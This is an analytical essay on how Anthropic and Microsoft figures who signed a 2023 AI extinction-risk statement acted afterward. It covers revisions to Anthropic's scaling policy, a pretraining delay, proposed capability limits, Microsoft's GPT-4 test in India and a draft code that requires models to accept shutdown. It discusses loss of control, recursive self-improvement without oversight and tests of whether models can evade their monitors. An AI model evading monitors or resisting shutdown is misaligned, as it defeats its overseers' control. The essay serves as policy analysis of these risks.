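Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, four months after the 2023 statement. It set AI Safety Levels, which tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP* (2025) compares to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models at intervals as training scaled up. If a model came close to a dangerous capability, such as giving someone real help in making a biological weapon, the company had to have the next level of safeguards ready or else pause training or hold back the model. Anthropic foresaw loosening this requirement only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly.

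In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of its policy for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out from its tests that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Kaplan told Time that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was dangerous, but wanted to err towards caution where it couldn't exclude the risk. To comply with the policy, Anthropic added programs that scan conversations for weapons-related material and block it, and tightened security around the model's weights. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

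### The pause comes out of the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of safety goals. It said it would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

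Kaplan defended the change in another interview with Time and denied that it was a U-turn. He said that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company had also hoped that the science would provide clear red lines, but found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one.

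The tests can be uncertain, as they were for Opus 4, but that is no reason to drop a pause. In 2025 Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for more caution, and it could have continued to do so. Its argument rests mainly on competition, but it already had plenty of competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to stop is only worth something if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. The remaining commitment depends on two judgements by Anthropic's own leaders, one of them about whether the company is ahead of its competitors.

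### Letting AI train its successors

Two months before that revision, Kaplan told the Guardian that humanity would have to decide, some time between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He called this the biggest decision yet. An AI about as capable as a person would make a more capable one, which would make another, and "you don't know where you end up." He said this could bring enormous benefits or cause people to lose control. This warning is much more specific than the one he signed in 2023.

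ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speed-up.

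On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main reasons, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety progress by January wasn't good enough. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects.

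He added an experiment in which Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that even this short wait prevents the tightest form of the loop, where a new model immediately starts improving the next, and gives researchers some time to study the new model.

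How much do these measures buy? Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put both into their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, research continuing | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
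| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The first row is small because the researchers keep working while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and all the figures have wide uncertainty. But even if the model is far off, a six-week postponement would still cause a delay of much less than six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

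A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Charts that Kaplan published four days later are consistent with this. They include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November one has a sharply lower loss and is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. The delay may still be genuine, since moving 100 people off capabilities work is a sacrifice that a natural gap in the schedule doesn't require. But Anthropic already had a model much stronger than its public ones when it postponed the next one.

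### Kaplan on how to measure a limit

Kaplan published those charts in reply to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he thought pretraining loss was a poor basis for a limit, even though he had shown how predictably it falls.

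His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A cap on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. It might also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

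Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law. Limits on compute may therefore miss capable models as well.

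The numbers are good evidence against using loss alone. The argument isn't obviously self-serving, because the November model would also stand out on the capability score Kaplan prefers. The practical weakness of his version is that capability tests become less useful over time and people argue about what they measure. Kaplan's own company gave up its red lines partly because test results were too unclear to act on. He would need to explain why a limit built from several such tests would work better.

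### Building it because others will

Kaplan's case for dropping the pause rests on an argument Anthropic has made since its founding. The argument is that somebody will soon build very powerful AI whether or not a particular careful company takes part, and that how dangerous it is depends on how its builders train, test and guard it. On this view, a careful company at the frontier will do this better than whoever would otherwise have its place, and can get others to do it better too. The argument holds only if, by taking part, the company doesn't speed up the race so much that the added danger cancels the gain.

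In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how the influence is supposed to work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Safety research is another reason. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology."

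A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, offered illustrative odds of 80% that things go right if the careful company builds the AI and 60% if someone else does. These odds help show where the argument could fail. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 40%. If it competes and has a chance *s* of getting there first, the risk falls by 20 × *s* percentage points but rises by whatever danger the faster race adds. With a one-in-three chance of winning, competing reduces the overall risk only if the added danger is below about 7 points. This calculation leaves out the company's influence on rivals, which would strengthen Amodei's argument, and nobody has measured the added danger.

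Critics think it is large. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes the charge in its title. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic induces everyone else to race too. He also thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, so there is less to gain from others copying them.

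The critics have some support from history, because "others will build it anyway" becomes truer each time someone acts on it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming and that someone other than Google, which owned Legg's DeepMind, should build it first. Altman and Musk went on to found OpenAI. Kaplan and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Sutskever later left to found Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic has also become less restrained. After a conversation with Amodei, the investor Dustin Moskovitz believed that the company had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch, though it never made that a firm public promise.

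Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but replies that a leader has more influence in moving others towards good practice, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls building too fast reckless, but says that not building would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

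This is a decent argument for staying near the front but a much weaker one for being first, since Amodei himself says the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. It also barely covers what companies should do if they could all slow down together, which is what Kaplan asked governments to prepare for when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Lifland would go further and pause AI research now, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

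## Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft

Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz signed the 2023 statement while working at Microsoft, which did far more to sell frontier AI than to develop it. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, supplied the computers OpenAI trained its models on, and put those models into Bing, Office and other products. Scott, the CTO, did much to bring about that partnership. Horvitz, the chief scientific officer, is a researcher who had been organising studies of AI's long-term effects since 2008.

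### Scott and the OpenAI deal

Scott had doubts about OpenAI at first. In early 2018, when it wanted a bigger deal for computing power, he wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. That March he also wondered whether OpenAI's large donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

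Elon Musk's lawyers used that email in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. Scott testified on 13 May 2026 that he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the deal it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Scott said he stopped worrying later in 2018, when he learned over dinner that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit arm.

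Google's progress changed Scott's view of the investment. On 12 June 2019 he sent Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates a long email, which became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The email thread, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), discusses how the ambition of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was shaping everything from data centres to chips. The Decoder reported that Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in machine learning and that Gmail's autocomplete was "getting scarily good". When he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's, he became "very, very worried" (quoted in Confino, 2024). Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

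Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. In an appendix to their memo, Scott warned that without OpenAI, Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. The board agreed, and within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

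Scott's reason for joining the race was simpler than Anthropic's. He thought others would build powerful AI and leave Microsoft behind. The reported passages of the memo don't discuss catastrophe, but a memo asking a board for money would be expected to focus on commercial reasons, so the omission is weak evidence of what he privately believed. The documents do show that he helped speed up the race four years before he signed the statement on extinction risk.

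Microsoft's stake in that race grew. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June 2026. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, which had committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

Some third-hand evidence suggests that Scott put commercial pressure on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment. She complained about this target in 2022. However, her testimony about Altman's honesty is a reason to doubt his account of what Scott wanted.

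### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft's role in reviewing the safety of OpenAI's models is more relevant to the 2023 statement than the size of its investment in OpenAI. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it.

Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, described the episode at the trial in May 2026. TechCrunch reported that she didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people could rely on the process once models became more dangerous. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation from the previous month reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went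 ahead anyway, with users who did not know what they were testing.

In June 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that some of the tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4.

Campbell is right about precedent. The board could only protect anyone if both companies waited for it, even though a search engine that gives a few strange answers is no threat to human survival. Murati insisted on a review of another model at OpenAI, but nobody at Microsoft is known to have done so before the India test. It isn't known whether Scott approved the test or even heard about it beforehand, so the episode counts against the company's safety practice more than against him.

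### Choosing OpenAI's new board

Scott's part in the crisis of November 2023 is better documented. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before Altman did. Four days later, Altman texted with Nadella and Scott about possible new directors. Scott answered one name with a "strong no" and then "Strong strong no". He also joked that he could leave Microsoft for six months and take a board seat himself.

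The public version of the messages leaves out the names of rejected candidates, so outsiders can't tell whether he objected to their views on safety, their temperament or something else. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". Microsoft had good reason to want a stable board, since hundreds of OpenAI employees were threatening to leave. But it was odd for OpenAI's largest investor to help screen directors whose job was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of its investors' interests.

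Microsoft's 2019 investment also gave it approval rights over major corporate decisions at OpenAI, such as mergers and changes to the company's structure. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request. These rights wouldn't have let Scott hold back a model, but they gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary business.

In the spring of 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their deal and removed another safeguard, a clause in the original partnership that could have cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. They also extended Microsoft's licence through 2032. The clause was a poor safety measure because it depended on OpenAI's own declaration and AGI has no agreed definition. Still, it was one of the few provisions in the contract that treated AGI differently from other new products.

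### What Scott has said

Scott supported regulating AI before he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. He told Tech Brew in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott thinks AI should be regulated* (2022) that the industry's pace could make it hard for some companies to slow down and develop technology carefully.

Scott's reported emails and testimony don't deal with extinction or with people losing control of AI, and it is unclear whether he has explained his signature anywhere else. That makes him the hardest of the six to assess. Legg and Kaplan have both explained their worries, but Scott's signature could mean anything from serious alarm to a feeling that the statement was too reasonable to refuse. He was still CTO when he testified in May 2026, and there has been no news of a change since.

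A month after Scott and Horvitz signed, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind* (Pitchers, 2023) reported the opposite view from the company's president, Brad Smith. Smith did want human oversight and international coordination. Because he contradicted the statement, Microsoft's public position doesn't help explain why Scott and Horvitz signed it. It would have been strange for Smith to publicly deny the danger if Microsoft had planned to use fear of extinction as publicity, so the two men more likely signed for themselves.

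### Horvitz's panel of 2008–09

Horvitz has a much longer record on the subject. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, he set up a panel in 2008 to consider where AI might lead. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

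One group within the panel looked at an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and returning attention to shorter-term problems that researchers could act on. The co-chairs thought the biologists of 1975 had faced an urgent situation, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their own progress.

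Someone could accept all this and still sign the 2023 statement, which doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. But the priorities conflict. In 2009 the experts wanted to reassure people about catastrophe and redirect their attention, whereas the statement Horvitz signed in 2023 calls for making it a global priority alongside nuclear war. The 2009 report summarised the views of a group, not necessarily Horvitz's own, but he convened the group and co-wrote the summary.

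The panel was less complacent than its headline finding suggested. Some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely one was. Members broadly supported research on verifying how complex systems behave, which later became a large part of AI safety. A second group worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI for malware and for secretive, long-running operations against individuals, and wanted defensive research to start before there was evidence of such attacks.

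Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later recalled in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that researchers in 2009 had found the warnings alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By his account, a good fraction of them had changed their minds about five years later, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

Horvitz moved more slowly, or at least more quietly. In 2014 he founded the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project that commissions regular reports on AI's effects. In his memo *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he traced the project to the panel, listed loss of control among the topics worth studying, and asked what research might address a dangerous superintelligence. But in January 2015, discussing the fear that people would lose control of certain kinds of AI, he told the BBC, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to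 happen."

### GPT-4 and after

In March 2023, two months before the statement, Horvitz and 13 Microsoft colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had spent months giving an early version of GPT-4 unusual problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields to see whether it could do more than repeat its training data. They concluded that people could reasonably view the model as an early, incomplete version of AGI. It also failed at some tasks, particularly those that required planning ahead, and they linked these failures to the way it produces text one word at a time.

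Outside researchers objected that they couldn't repeat the tests, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that the public never got. Microsoft also had billions of dollars at stake in GPT-4. The paper lists GPT-4's failures, which makes it more credible than an advertisement, but the phrase "sparks of AGI" was useful to Microsoft, which was selling the model.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called giving language models agency and motivations of their own an important direction for future research. It added that this would need great care over alignment, since such systems might act in the world and improve themselves. The 2009 panel had been sceptical about that possibility. GPT-4 may have changed Horvitz's mind, and the timing fits, but he could also have kept his old estimate of the odds and decided that even low odds now mattered more.

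In 2024 Horvitz and three other leaders of the One Hundred Year Study, Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, published ten recommendations. *Now, Later, and Lasting* called for a better scientific understanding of how neural models behave, and for work on both the immediate and the long-term effects of AI. Hendrycks had given a similar answer to critics of the 2023 statement.

Horvitz's most practical contribution has been to help improve the software that companies making DNA to order use to check for dangerous requests. In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, he and his colleagues tested whether this software could recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked entirely on computers, with tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins, and the software missed many of them. They worked with its suppliers to improve it before publishing, and the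 updated tools caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to still be harmful. The researchers restricted access to the sensitive details.

Horvitz found a weakness in DNA screening, a defence against AI-assisted pandemics, and helped repair it. Such a pandemic is one of the routes to catastrophe that the 2023 statement covers. The 2009 panel had also wanted this kind of research, which looks for malicious uses before attacks happen. The link to extinction is indirect, since a toxin can't spread from person to person and screening helps only if DNA suppliers use it. Even so, most of the six have done less to act on the statement they signed.

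### State AI laws

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws that regulate AI, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Guardian's *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* reports Horvitz's view that regulation "can speed us up done properly", because guidance and controls help the field to advance. He also said he was already concerned about AI being used for misinformation and for biological hazards. The article originally reported that he had said the ban would "hold us back", but The Guardian corrected it within days because he had used those words to imitate officials who oppose regulation.

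So Horvitz defended regulation in general but, in the remarks quoted, didn't say whether states should be free to pass it. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were lobbying for the ban on state regulation. Fred Humphries, who ran Microsoft's government affairs in Washington, told the Guardian that the company could not cope with 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. He said it supported "federal preemption on frontier models", meaning that national law would override state law on those models' safety and security, while states kept their traditional powers elsewhere. But Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found no mention of preemption in Microsoft's written policy submission.

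Microsoft had long wanted national rules. Five days before the 2023 statement, Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft* that the company had called for a US agency to regulate advanced models, with safeguards similar to those that banks use against fraud and terrorism. A single good federal law would be easier to follow than 50 state laws, and might be stricter than most of them. But if Congress blocks the state laws first and passes its own later, or never, the largest models have no binding safety rules in the meantime. A company worried about extinction would have reason to insist that Congress pass the federal law before blocking state ones.

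The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous support for state laws, because senators had objected to how the drafters had fitted the ban into the budget process. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the ban back.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of a code meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal, which covers technology in education, reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used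 the draft in training.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is the public advocate of this policy. He co-founded DeepMind with Legg and was running another company when he signed the 2023 statement. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), he presented the code as a constitution of sorts for future models. He had already made a broader promise in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might "run away from us". Neither Scott nor Horvitz is known to have had a part in the code or the promise.

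Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) addresses loss of control far more directly than any known statement by Scott. However, it covers only MAI models, which Microsoft builds itself. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, including the successors of the one it tested in India before the safety board had reviewed it.
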